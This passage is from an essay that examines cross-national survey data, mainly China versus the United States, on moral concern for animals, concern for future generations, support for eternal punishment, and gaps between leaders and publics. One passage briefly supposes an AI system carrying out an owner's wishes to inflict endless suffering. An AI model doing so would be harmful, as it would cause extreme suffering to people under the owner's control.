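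The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, is only weakly correlated with these percentages (r = 0.33), and with only 14 countries the correlation could easily be due to chance. The index better predicts how close people place dogs to humans, accounting for about 37% of the variation between countries when Pakistan is excluded. Pakistan is an outlier because of religious attitudes to dogs.

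Concern for animals can also have different motives in rich and poor countries. A farmer whose family depends on two cows needs them to be healthy, and would sincerely say that their welfare is important. In Bangladesh, 82.5% said the welfare of farmed animals was important, but only 52.7% said they would pay more for products from better-treated animals, even if they could afford to. If AI made such a country rich and its people no longer depended on livestock, this kind of concern might shrink.

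In other studies, Kirkland and colleagues found no clear link between national income and total moral concern, but Law and colleagues found that people in more developed countries were more likely to value nature above humans. Greater wealth may therefore change which beings people favour without increasing their total moral concern. Comparing Western countries with rich Asian ones, such as Japan and South Korea, would help to separate the effects of wealth from those of culture.

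### Attitudes and farms

If attitudes to animals predicted how a society treats them, American farms should treat animals at least slightly better than Chinese farms do. Faunalytics' *Animal Welfare’s ‘Consumer-Citizen Gap’ In China* notes that China has no comprehensive law on farmed animal welfare. American federal law isn't much stronger. The Animal Welfare Act exempts animals raised for food, and the federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens, which make up most of the land animals Americans eat. Some states do ban the smallest cages, sometimes because voters chose to in a referendum.

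Americans also eat more meat per person, perhaps nearly twice as much as Chinese people. Sixth Tone reported that China consumes more than twice as much meat in total as the United States, but China has over four times as many people. Chinese consumption rose from less than 10 kilograms of meat per person in 1976 to more than 80 kilograms of meat and fish at the time of the Faunalytics survey. Higher incomes seem to have increased the number of animals on Chinese farms far more than they have improved the animals' treatment.

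According to Faunalytics' *Attitudes Toward Farmed Animals In The BRIC Countries*, a third or fewer of respondents in China and in the United States believed that eating meat directly contributes to animal suffering. For *Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy*, Bryant, Hopwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 20,802 people in 23 countries, including China and the United States. In each country, the average guess for the share of farm animals living on large industrial farms was between 50% and 70%. As a rough check, the researchers compared these guesses with the share of egg-laying hens kept in cages, which was higher in 18 of the 21 countries with data. The share of caged hens was 50% or less only in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. This is some evidence that north-western Europe differs from the rest of the world, but not that the West as a whole differs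 from China.

Bryant and colleagues found that support for farmed animal welfare was somewhat higher in countries with stronger laws (a standardised effect of 0.14, or 0.19 after adjusting for national income and other factors). Public concern may have led to the laws or resulted from them. The link is weak, so a survey showing that 80% of a country's people care about farmed animals is poor evidence that its government would protect them.

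### Moral concern for AI systems

The 36-country study didn't include AI systems among its 30 beings, and the nearest evidence is from the United States. *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026) combined four online samples of 3,201 American adults in total, who had completed a longer version of the scale. According to the news site PsyPost, the longer list included artificial intelligences such as supercomputers, and both liberals and conservatives ranked family and friends far above outgroups, nature and AI. These results can't be used to predict how Chinese respondents would rate AI. Their total scores on the original scale can't either, because a person can feel moral concern for every animal on the list and still think that a computer program has no welfare to protect.

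## Concern for future generations

The 30 beings on the original Moral Expansiveness Scale don't include people who haven't been born yet. Other surveys have questions about "the future", but the answers are hard to interpret because the questions measure at least three different things. Patience is the willingness to wait to get a larger reward oneself. (Economists use the term time preference for how much less a person values a benefit because it comes later.) Optimism is the expectation that one's country will do well. Moral concern is caring what happens to people not yet born, whether or not one expects them to prosper.

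A person can save for the future, be optimistic about their country or care about future generations without doing the other two. Suppose Ines pays into a pension every month and expects her country to flourish, but doesn't care what happens after her death. Tom borrows to pay his rent and thinks his country is in decline, but he would accept higher taxes to protect people born in 2200. Ines would look more future-oriented in many surveys, but future people would be better off with Tom in charge.

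### Patience with one's own money

The best worldwide data on patience come from the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) describe in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. In 2012, Gallup interviewed about 80,000 people in 76 countries, including 1,072 in the United States and 2,574 in China.

Respondents imagined choosing between 100 euros today and a larger sum in 12 months, with the amounts adjusted to local incomes. The later sum was 154 euros in the first question, then 125 for people who had chosen to wait or 185 for people who had chosen the money today. According to Falk, Becker and colleagues' *Online Appendix*, five such questions sorted people into 32 levels, from those who would wait a year for 103 euros to those who wouldn't wait even for 215. Respondents also rated their willingness to give up something today to benefit more later. The choices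 make up 71% of the final score and the self-rating 29%, because these weights best predicted how 409 German students behaved in choices involving real money.

On the resulting scale, 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation among individuals, as Our World in Data's *Cross-country variation in patience* (2018) explains. The United States scores 0.81, behind only Sweden (1.07) and the Netherlands (0.95), according to Science Focus' *Top 10*. The United Kingdom is tenth with 0.54. China is not among the top ten, so it scores no higher than that and is at least 0.27 standard deviations below the United States. If China were just outside the top ten, Chinese and American scores would overlap by about 89%. If it were at the world average, they would overlap by about 69%. (Both figures assume bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.)

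None of this shows that Americans care more about future people. Applying people's financial impatience to other people's lives would give absurd results. Someone who needs 154 euros next year to give up 100 today would have to value one life now as much as about 49,000 lives in 25 years (1.54 to the power of 25). Even at the most patient answer, 103 euros, one life today would be worth 19 lives a century from now.

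Patience also depends on circumstances. Someone who can't pay this month's rent has a good reason to take the 100 euros. When Falk and colleagues tested the questions in 22 countries, people who had lived through high inflation said they would always take the money now, because they didn't know what it would be worth later. The team then told respondents to assume that prices would stay the same, but people may still have doubted that the later payment would arrive. Average patience alone accounts for 39% of the variation in (the logarithm of) national income per head. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* (190researchblog) summarises further work by members of the team that also links patience to better education and stronger democratic institutions. The American score may therefore partly reflect living in a rich country where people usually get the money they are promised. Chinese households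 also save a much larger share of their income than American ones, which is not what one would expect from the scores.

### Optimism about the country

Earlier studies found that people in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey expected mostly good events in their own lives but mostly bad ones in their country's future. In *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was also true in China. They asked 226 students at Peking University and 220 adults recruited online to imagine specific events and rate them from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The averages were as follows.

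| | Next week | Next year | In 10–15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own future | 4.84 | 5.40 | 5.36 |
| Students, China's future | 4.83 | 5.31 | 5.67 |
| Other adults, own future | 5.38 | 5.87 | 5.74 |
| Other adults, China's future | 5.22 | 5.52 | 5.79 |

The differences between personal and national futures were small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier Chinese study, the same people had imagined both futures, which might have made them reluctant to rate their country's prospects below their own. Wang and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning each person to imagine only one. They acknowledge that nationalism and self-censorship could still have raised the ratings. They also suggest that official news, which tends to present events positively, helps make people optimistic.

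Wang and colleagues collected their data in 2020, during the pandemic, from students at an elite university and from adults with an average age of about 30. They didn't survey any Americans, so the contrast with the United States depends on comparing separate studies. Still, the evidence consistently suggests that Chinese people are more hopeful about their country than Americans are about theirs.

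This optimism could make people either more or less willing to help future generations. If each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount to their well-being, as in the model of the 60-country survey, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Economists use this reasoning to justify giving less weight to benefits for richer descendants. It also implies that someone who expects future people to be rich should see less need to sacrifice for them. But an optimist may also be more confident that the sacrifices would achieve something.

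### What people in four countries said

Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues measured concern and optimism in *Governing for Future Generations* (2021). In 2019 they surveyed 1,084 people in Sweden, 1,298 in Spain, 1,176 in South Korea and 1,165 in China, using online panels run by the polling company Ipsos MORI.

Respondents first learned that the questions were about how today's decisions could affect people "who are not even born yet". They then said how often they thought about such people, how much they cared about those people's quality of life, and how willing they would be to lower their own standard of living so that future people could live better. Later questions covered government policies, future living standards and trust in institutions. The first three rows of the table show the share of respondents who answered 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

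| | Sweden | Spain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care about future people's quality of life | 74% | 83% | 54% | 95% |
| Confident that the policy they were asked about would help future people | 54% | 64% | 64% | 87% |
| Trust parliament or congress | 56% | 55% | 28% | 93% |
| Expect living standards to rise | 29% | 23% | 52% | 83% |

In every country, more than half of respondents also rated their willingness to accept a lower standard of living at 5 or higher, from 52% in South Korea to 83% in China. But 5 is the midpoint of the scale, so all these shares include people who may have had no strong view.

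The Chinese sample is also far from typical. It covers only people aged 18 to 50, and 86% of them had studied beyond secondary school, compared with 50% in Sweden. According to the team's data record, *How Much Do People Value Future Generations?*, the Chinese respondents were disproportionately young and urban. Fairbrother and colleagues designed the study to find out whether the same attitudes go together in different places, and they warn against ranking the four countries. Still, South Korea's low figures suggest that East Asian culture alone doesn't explain China's high ones.

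### Why people who care may oppose the policies

Most respondents said they cared about future people, but many did not support policies intended to help them. Fairbrother and colleagues propose that people don't trust the government to make the policies work, an alternative to the usual explanation that people are selfish. If officials are corrupt or incompetent, a tax to reduce global warming could make people poorer today without helping anyone later, so even a very altruistic person might reasonably oppose it.

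Each respondent rated one randomly chosen policy, either to reduce global warming or to reduce the national debt. All the descriptions mentioned short-term costs and future benefits. Some also specified that the government would raise taxes, fund research (for global warming) or cut spending (for debt). *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same surveys, estimated how much each factor changed support on a scale from 0 to 10.

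| | Sweden | Spain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on global warming, not debt | +0.74 | +1.36 | +0.81 | +0.59 |
| Policy would raise taxes | −0.91 | −1.10 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| One standard deviation more concern | +0.98 | +0.84 | +0.66 | +0.43 |
| One standard deviation more trust | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.61 | +0.76 |

Because the wording was randomly assigned, the first two rows show its effects. The other two rows show only that people with more concern or trust were more supportive. In this analysis, concern and trust were about equally important across the four countries combined, but in the published version, trust was more important in all four.

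The two versions measured concern differently, which may explain the change. The 2020 index of concern included willingness to accept a lower standard of living, while the 2021 index included only thinking and caring about future people. This willingness predicts support for the policies better than thinking and caring do, so leaving it out makes concern look less important. Whether trust outweighs concern therefore depends partly on whether willingness to sacrifice counts as concern. The measure of trust also changed, from trust in four institutions to trust in parliament alone. In China, trust outweighed concern in both versions.

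A second experiment tested the distrust explanation more directly. Some respondents said how confident they were that future people would benefit if the government reduced global warming or the national debt. Others were asked about a government that only "said" it was introducing policies to do so. In Sweden, Spain and South Korea, people were less confident when the government had only announced policies, which shows that they doubted their governments could achieve these reductions. Chinese respondents were no less confident, perhaps because they trusted their government more or were reluctant to suggest that it would break its word.

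Confidence that a policy would work seems to explain much of the link between trust and support. When Fairbrother and colleagues added it to their statistical model, the estimated effect of trust fell by more than 60%. But some people may doubt that a policy would work because they don't want to pay for it. Respondents who had earlier rated a policy involving higher taxes were less confident about government policies in a later question, even when it didn't mention tax.

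In all four countries, people who expected living standards to rise were more willing to make sacrifices for future generations, the opposite of what the economists' reasoning implies. Optimists also trusted institutions more and were more confident that policies would work. Fairbrother and colleagues conclude that ordinary people don't think about the future the way economists do. If this pattern holds for China as a whole, the public's optimism should make long-term policies easier to introduce there.

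The study didn't include the United States, where confidence in the national government is much lower than in China. If the distrust explanation also holds for Americans, they could care about future people as much as Chinese respondents do and still support fewer policies to protect them. The American government would then do less for future generations than its citizens' concern would suggest.

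Public trust in government doesn't guarantee that future people will be treated well. People who support a policy because they trust the government may also support a harmful one if officials describe it as an investment in the future. The more people trust the government, the more the result depends on what its leaders want. In China, unlike in the other three countries, concern for future generations was more strongly linked to support for the policies among people with more trust. Chinese leaders who lost the public's trust might therefore also lose some of the support that comes with this concern.

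### Twelve principles in seven countries

*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), published by Japan's Canon Institute for Global Studies, reports an online survey of 3,619 people in the United States, China, France, Japan, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. About 500 people in each country completed it between November 2024 and January 2025. They rated twelve principles about what people today owe to future people, from 0 (highly inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). The table gives the average ratings for six of the principles.

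| Principle | United States | China | Japan | India | All seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nature and society clean for future people | 4.87 | 5.28 | 4.68 | 5.39 | 5.21 |
| Avoid harming future people | 4.95 | 4.90 | 4.65 | 5.22 | 5.10 |
| Don't cause the end of humanity and civilisation | 4.91 | 5.21 | 4.60 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Ensure that future people have satisfactory lives | 4.78 | 4.92 | 4.20 | 5.13 | 4.90 |
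| Maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.65 | 4.86 | 4.19 | 5.17 | 4.84 |
| Make future people as well off as we are | 4.72 | 4.69 | 3.97 | 5.06 | 4.71 |

Hiromitsu and colleagues divide the principles into two groups. "Survival justice" covers avoiding harm and preserving the environment and civilisation, and people in all seven countries rated these principles highly. "Distributive justice" covers how to share benefits and burdens between generations, and the authority and recognition that make such sharing legitimate. Ratings of these principles differed more between countries. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, Japan's ratings were 0.23 points below those of the United States on survival justice and 0.49 points below on distributive justice. France's ratings were lower than those of the United States only on distributive justice, while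 ratings in India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa were higher on both.

China didn't differ clearly from the United States on either group of principles. The largest difference on any principle was 0.41 points, for keeping nature and society clean, and the two countries' averages for equality between generations were almost identical. Hiromitsu and colleagues suggest that societies lose interest in distribution as they mature and their growth slows. But this pattern is based on only seven countries, so Japan has a large influence on it, and Japan differs from India in many other ways.

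The division into two groups is also less firm than it looks. People tended to approve of everything, and when the researchers combined all the responses, they found no stable set of underlying factors. They got clearer results after subtracting each country's average rating. This removes a general habit of agreeing, but it also guarantees that some principles will be above average and others below, so the two groups will tend to look opposed. The standard deviation of country averages was about 0.28 points for the survival principles and 0.36 for the distributive ones, so support for survival was only somewhat more uniform across countries.

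Differences between the samples make the American and Chinese results harder to compare. Only two of the 498 Chinese respondents were 65 or older, compared with 111 of the 494 Americans. About 85% of the Chinese respondents had a college degree, compared with 33% of the Americans, and 92% lived in cities, compared with 36% of the Americans. Statistical adjustment can't show how older or rural Chinese people would have answered, because so few took part.

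People can also approve of these principles without giving anything up, so Hiromitsu and colleagues asked which principles would be persuasive if a government used them to justify a particular policy. For a tax rise to combat climate change, 9% of respondents across the seven countries found none of them persuasive. Many of these people had rated the principles favourably. Of those who found none persuasive, 18% mentioned tax and 6% mentioned government when explaining their answer, compared with 3% and 2% of the other respondents.

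These explanations fit a dislike of paying somewhat better than distrust of government, though someone who complains about a tax may also doubt that the government would spend it well. The difference matters for a country that AI had made rich, because greater wealth would make long-term policies easier to pay for but would not by itself make people trust the government running them.

In another scenario, the government proposed to ban the development of a technology, such as AI or nuclear technology, that would benefit people today but harm future people. About 36% of respondents found the duty to avoid harm a persuasive reason for the ban, 33% chose the duty not to end humanity, and 11% found none of the principles persuasive. People could choose several principles, and those who found one persuasive did not necessarily support the ban.

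### How much Americans think other people care

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked 499 Americans about their own concern and another 499 to guess the average American's answers. Both samples were online, with quotas to match the national population. The first group placed each generation, from the present one to the 50th after it, in a zone of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, counting 25 years as a generation. Both groups also answered questions about how many future generations society and the government should consider.

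| | Average answer, in generations | Other Americans' guess |
|---|---|---|
| When moral concern falls to zero | 28 | 21 |
| To consider in society's decisions | 17 | 13 |
| To consider in the government's decisions | 16 | 13 |

Law and colleagues argue that people who underestimate how much others care about future generations may not bother to campaign for long-term policies, and that politicians who underestimate voters' concern may not bother to propose them. They also doubt that respondents exaggerated their own concern to fit in, since Americans don't believe that such concern is widespread.

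But people often think they are more moral than average. If respondents overstated their own concern and others guessed the national level correctly, the results would look the same. A test with real costs, such as letting people donate part of their payment to a project that would benefit only people born after 2100, would help show which explanation is right.

The average of 28 generations, or about 700 years, is also far from most people's answers. The standard deviation was 21.2 generations, compared with 14.4 for an even spread of answers from 0 to 50, which means many answers must have been near one end or the other. Some Americans seem to stop caring after a few generations, while others seem to care about every generation on the list. Law and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 20% of Americans showed very high concern that didn't decline with distance in time.

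Support for legal protection of future people is different from moral concern for them. Law and colleagues cite a 2021 survey on legal protection by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter as evidence that people want future generations to have a voice in policy. But its respondents were legal academics from the English-speaking world, so it doesn't show what the general public thinks and can't be used to compare the United States with China.

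### Grandchildren and distant centuries

A person who worries about their grandchildren may be indifferent to people born in 500 years. This matters because distant generations could contain far more people. About 132 million babies were born in 2024. At that rate, 3.3 billion people would be born every 25 years, so concern for the next two generations would include 6.6 billion people, and concern for the next 16 would include 53 billion. Birth rates may well fall, but the next 16 generations would probably still contain several times as many people as the next two.

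| Survey | What people judged | How far ahead | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | Their own money | 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Their own or their country's future | Up to 15 years | No | Yes |
| Fairbrother and colleagues | People not yet born | No date given | No | Yes |
| Hiromitsu and colleagues | Duties to future people | No date given | Yes | Yes |
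| Law and colleagues | Each of the next 50 generations | Up to 1,250 years | Yes | No |

When a question gives no date, respondents can imagine any future people they like. "People who are not even born yet" includes a baby due next month. Some evidence suggests that respondents think of their own families. In all four countries that Fairbrother and colleagues surveyed, people with children at home were more concerned about future generations, by 0.20 to 0.32 standard deviations. Hiromitsu and colleagues also found that parents rated the principles more highly. Older people were less concerned in the first survey but slightly more concerned in the second.

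One of Hiromitsu and colleagues' principles, not causing the end of humanity and civilisation, does concern the distant future, and Chinese and American respondents both rated it highly. But someone might support it just because they don't want anyone alive today to die in a catastrophe.

Law and colleagues' survey is the only one of the five that asked about particular generations centuries away, and its format may have influenced the answers. Respondents who saw a list of 50 generations could have assumed that caring about dozens of them is normal. The survey also counted people as concerned about a generation if they placed it at the fringes of the moral circle, which implies no obligation to it. The average of 16 generations for government decisions is probably more relevant to what people want from a state. Asking the same questions in China, with some respondents seeing a list of only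 10 generations, would show whether the two publics differ and how much the length of the list affects the answers.

Over centuries, policies could also change how many people ever live. Some philosophers think that a world with more people is better, other things being equal, as long as their lives are good. Fairbrother and colleagues asked about this idea using twelve versions of a question about increasing the world's population. In some versions, living standards would fall, stay the same or be high. Some included a reminder that more people would get the chance to live, or that fewer would if the population didn't grow.

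In Sweden, telling people that living standards would not change raised support for population growth by 0.70 points out of 10, and reminding them that more people would get to live raised it by 0.68. In China the effects were 0.48 and 0.37, while in South Korea none of the wordings made a clear difference. Many people seem to oppose population growth partly because they assume it would make everyone poorer. Many also seem not to have thought much about the question before, since a single sentence could change their answers.

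## Support for eternal punishment in four countries

Some people want others to suffer. Questions about sharing or moral concern can't detect this wish, because someone who gives a stranger nothing in the survey on sharing money may just not care about strangers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an online essay by David Althaus, Clare Harris and others, reports a survey on the most extreme version of the wish, that some people should feel unbearable pain forever. The survey covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and China, as well as Turkey and Saudi Arabia.

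The survey results have come up in the debate over AI leadership. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) preferred an American lead to one by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), partly because most recent moral progress seemed to have started in the West. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied in the comments that the belief that some behaviour deserves eternal divine punishment is also far more prominent in the West. Dai was torn, but leaned slightly toward a CCP-dominated future. Althaus answered with figures from the survey, in which more Chinese than American respondents supported eternal punishment.

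### Why the wish might matter

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not that deters or protects anyone. Most people are retributivists to some extent, but Althaus and colleagues think they usually want to punish only serious offenders and don't want the pain to be extreme or permanent. Fanatics may drop both limits. Althaus had pointed out earlier that they may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer, which would be most of humanity.

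Another limit on torturers has always been that their victims die. The main concern in the essay is that advanced AI could let someone inflict extreme suffering on a vast number of people, potentially forever and at little cost. This would require some way of keeping people, or digital copies of them, alive indefinitely. Acting on a wish to inflict such suffering might also become as easy as answering a survey, if an AI system prompted its owner for instructions and then carried them out.

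Althaus and colleagues also expect people's intentions to matter more as technology improves. Infectious disease and starvation kill far fewer people than they did in 1800, and if this continues, most of the remaining harm may be harm that somebody wants. In a comment, Althaus contrasts such harm with the suffering of wild animals. People who love wilderness don't want its animals to suffer, so they might accept technology that ended the suffering and preserved the wilderness, but someone who wants the suffering itself would not accept such a compromise.

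### Who counts as a consistent endorser

The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults online and kept the answers of 1,084. They counted a respondent as a consistent endorser of creating hell only if the person did all of the following:

- agreed, with a rating of at least 5 out of 7, that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever"
- chose "forever" from 11 options when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
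- answered that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

One percent of humanity is more than 80 million people, so anyone who met this definition and understood percentages was thinking of more people than just a few tyrants. The researchers also applied the definition with two other statements in place of the one about hell.

| Statement | United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
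|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These ranges don't give China's own result. In the comment replying to Dai, Althaus put consistent endorsement of "such statements" at about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States. If those figures are each country's lowest and highest results on the same three statements, then support for creating hell is about 19% in China, because no country in its group scored below 19% on that statement, and about 14% in the United States, because no country in its group scored above 11% on the other two.

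The gap on creating hell is then about 5 percentage points, and the two samples have 95% of their answers in common, compared with 36% on freedom and security. If China and the United States each supplied about 200 of the 1,084 respondents, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points, so chance alone could have produced a gap of 5 points. The survey is weak evidence that Chinese people are more retributive than Americans, and it does not support the idea that the wish for eternal punishment is mainly Western.

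### Careless respondents

Some people rush through online surveys because they earn more that way. According to *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020), estimates of the share of inattentive respondents in self-administered surveys often reach 30 to 50%. Carelessness distorts results most when the opinion is rare. Suppose 1% of people hold some view, and 10% of respondents answer yes or no at random. The survey will show about 6% support, most of it from the people who answered at random.

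Althaus and colleagues removed anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to not answering with complete honesty, or gave an impossible age. They also removed anyone whose answers for the percentage of people who deserve extremely happy lives and the percentage who deserve unbearable pain forever added up to more than 110. This rule excludes someone who drags both sliders to the far end, but about 60% of people who set both at random would pass.

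Dai noticed that in one set of published results, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal, unbearable pain. Dai found this implausible and concluded that either many people had answered at random or the researchers had mixed up the results. Althaus explained that those results were for 2,980 people, before most of the filtering. Among the Chinese respondents who passed the filters, a quarter said at least 10%. Dai replied that the Chinese respondents had evidently been less careful than the American and British ones, so even the filtered Chinese data were probably noisier.

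In the same thread, Harris, who analysed the survey, defended the result by arguing that someone answering at random would be very unlikely to meet the definition. Three of the seven ratings count as agreement, and "forever" is one of 11 durations, so the chance is 3/7 × 1/11, or about 3.9%. The third condition hardly lowers this, because almost any random position on the slider is at least 1%. OscarD similarly called the results "well above the lizardman constant", a joking name for the few percent of people who will agree to anything in a poll.

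If every respondent had answered at random, only 3.9% would have counted as consistent endorsers, about a fifth of the Chinese figure and just over a quarter of the American one. If 30% of the Chinese respondents answered at random, they contributed only 1.2 of the 19 percentage points, and about 25% of the careful respondents must have been consistent endorsers. Purely random answers would therefore make support for eternal punishment look lower than it is.

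But careless answers aren't always random. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that someone reading quickly might treat every question as asking whether evil people are bad, and give the harshest answer each time. Other people exaggerate for fun. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) describes a study of "mischievous responders", adolescents whose extreme or implausible answers distorted comparisons between groups. If 6% of the Chinese respondents chose the harshest answers without meaning them, and no Americans did, a true rate of 14% in both countries would appear as 14% in the United States and 19% in China.

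Harris also reported that the share of consistent endorsers stayed about the same when the analysis included everyone who had reached the questions. This doesn't rule out that careless answers inflated the result. If 18% of the 1,084 people who passed the checks were consistent endorsers and the other 2,000 or so had answered at random, including everyone would have cut the share to about 9%. Since the share didn't fall much, the people who failed the checks must have chosen severe answers about as often as those who passed. Perhaps many of them were sincere and the checks were too strict. Or perhaps careless people in this survey tended to give severe answers, in which case the careless people who passed the checks inflated the result.

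### Uneven samples

Data quality varied a great deal between countries. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the filters, the lowest share of the six countries. If each country started with the same number of people, about 67 Pakistanis remained, and about seven of them (10.5%) were consistent endorsers. The similarity between Pakistan and the two Western countries is therefore very weak evidence that their publics hold similar views.

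The researchers also recruited people through different websites, which can change who answers. They used Prolific for the British and American samples and Positly for China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. About 39% of the Americans from Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of a group of Americans from Positly, which is much closer to the national figure. Comparing the two American groups' answers about punishment would help show how much of the gap with China comes from using different websites.

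The filtered answers were also less consistent outside the West. In the American and British samples, 18–20% agreed that we should create hell, and more than half of them met the other two conditions. In the four samples from Positly, 51–57% agreed. Only about a third of the Chinese respondents who agreed met the other conditions, and in Pakistan only about a fifth did. Some may have liked the idea of hell as a deterrent without wanting anyone to stay there forever, but the pattern also fits Dai's suspicion that the filters had left a lot of noise.

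The apparent difference between China and the United States is at least 31 points for the single statement about hell, but only about 5 points for the combined definition. The combined definition is more trustworthy because it excludes many people who contradicted themselves. Results were similar but somewhat less retributive under a stricter filter, which kept 748 people who wrote thoughtful comments and whose percentages never added up to more than 100.

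### From hell to policy

Most people who believe in hell don't want humans to create one. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* reports a survey in which nearly 57% of American adults said that hell is a literal place of eternal punishment for some people, about four times the share of consistent endorsers in the American sample. Christians and Muslims traditionally hold that only God may send people to hell, so a believer could think it blasphemous for a government to try. Religion also can't easily explain the Chinese figure, because most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

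People can also want an enemy to suffer after death and still favor restraint toward enemies in this life. In an American poll taken days after US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, 65% agreed that he would be eternally punished in hell. According to Baptist News Global, 53% in the same poll said that the United States shouldn't use methods on its enemies that it wouldn't want used on its own soldiers. At least 18% must have held both views (65 + 53 − 100).

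The survey's questions are much further from real decisions than that. They don't name a victim, describe the pain or mention who would run the system, and agreeing has no consequences. Someone who picks "forever" in a few seconds might be horrified by a proposal to torture a particular prisoner for a second year. A more informative survey would ask whether such a prisoner should ever be allowed to die, or whether respondents would still support the punishment if it deterred nobody. OscarD suggested having an AI system interview the consistent endorsers and gently argue for less suffering, to see how firmly they hold their views.

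There is some evidence that the answers reflect more than a passing mood. Agreement with creating hell correlated with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with several statements expressing fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), such as that some texts or traditions are always correct and nobody should doubt them. These correlations are modest, and part of the link with fanaticism would come from people who tend to agree with any statement. The sadism scale has no items about people deserving to suffer, so the correlation with sadism isn't due to shared wording.

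### When a minority matters

In every country surveyed, at least three-quarters of respondents did not meet the definition of supporting eternal punishment, so a government that followed the majority would not build anything like hell. The minority's wishes would matter only if some of its members gained enough power to act on them. The chance of that depends on how many people have to agree.

Suppose, unrealistically, that a country picks its rulers at random from people like those in the survey. The table shows how likely consistent endorsers would be to control the decision, assuming they make up 14% of Americans and 19% of Chinese people.

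| Who decides | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 14% | 19% |
| A majority of a committee of seven | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| A majority of all adults | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A committee of seven is the size of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body. Moving from one ruler to a committee of this size reduces the risk by a factor of about 7 in China and 15 in the United States. The risk under a single ruler differs between the two countries by a factor of only 1.4, so on these numbers an American dictator would be more dangerous than a Chinese committee.

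Rulers aren't chosen at random from the public, and Althaus and colleagues think fanatics are more likely than other people to attempt a violent takeover and to succeed, because they are more willing to use terror and to die for their cause. They describe China's present government as authoritarian but pragmatic and secular rather than fanatical, and name only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule. Yet China's public is in the higher-scoring group in their survey, so a public's answers about hell may be a poor guide to the kind of government it has.

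A fanatical minority might not need to control a leading state. The essay also considers a future in which several powers survive indefinitely, each too well defended for the others to invade. A group that held even 1% of the territory and resources could then punish the people under its control for as long as it lasted, whatever the average person elsewhere thought.

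## Whether leaders hold the same values as their publics

A survey of citizens may not be a fair guide to their leaders' values, because leaders tend to be older, richer and better educated than the people they govern, and most of them competed hard for power. Political scientists have compared politicians and officials with ordinary citizens for decades, but mainly in democracies, and the comparisons almost never include top leaders.

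### The same experiment on politicians and citizens

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In each experiment, the researchers randomly varied a piece of information and measured how much it changed people's answers. Kertzer tested whether the effects on the two groups differed by more than chance would produce. For example, learning that another country has broken a treaty might lower support for the treaty by 20 points among citizens and 12 points among legislators, a difference of 8 points.

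The studies contained 162 such comparisons, and 39 (24%) showed a statistically significant difference. About eight would look significant by chance even if elites and citizens always reacted identically. After a correction that limits the share of false positives, 19 differences (11.7%) remained. Kertzer concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between elites and the public.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 comparisons that were placebos, had nothing to do with politics or only tested whether respondents had noticed the information. They also pooled similar comparisons within each study, which makes real differences easier to detect. The share of comparisons with significant differences after correction rose from 12% to 23%, but elites and citizens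 still reacted alike in most cases.

Their main reservation is that most of the experiments hardly affected anyone. Only 28 treatments clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 clearly changed those of elites. If a treatment moves neither group, the two will seem to react the same way, but this reveals little about how they think. Of the 28 treatments that worked on the public, 43% had a different effect on elites. Of the 30 that worked on elites, 63% had a different effect on the public.

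Those two percentages are probably too high. In a small experiment, chance can exaggerate a treatment's effect on politicians, which makes the treatment more likely to count as having worked and makes the politicians look different from the public. But small samples can also hide real differences. An experiment on 100 politicians, with 50 in each group, measures the effect on a yes-or-no answer only to within about 20 percentage points. The replication supports the conclusion that nobody has shown that elites usually react differently and that few experiments so far could have shown it, which is a weaker conclusion than Kertzer's.

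The two groups could react identically and still have different goals. Suppose 70% of a country's citizens and 20% of its generals want to invade a neighbour, and news of an ally's approval raises support by 10 points in both groups. A study of reactions would find no difference between them, even though most generals don't want the war that most citizens want.

### Agreement on policy

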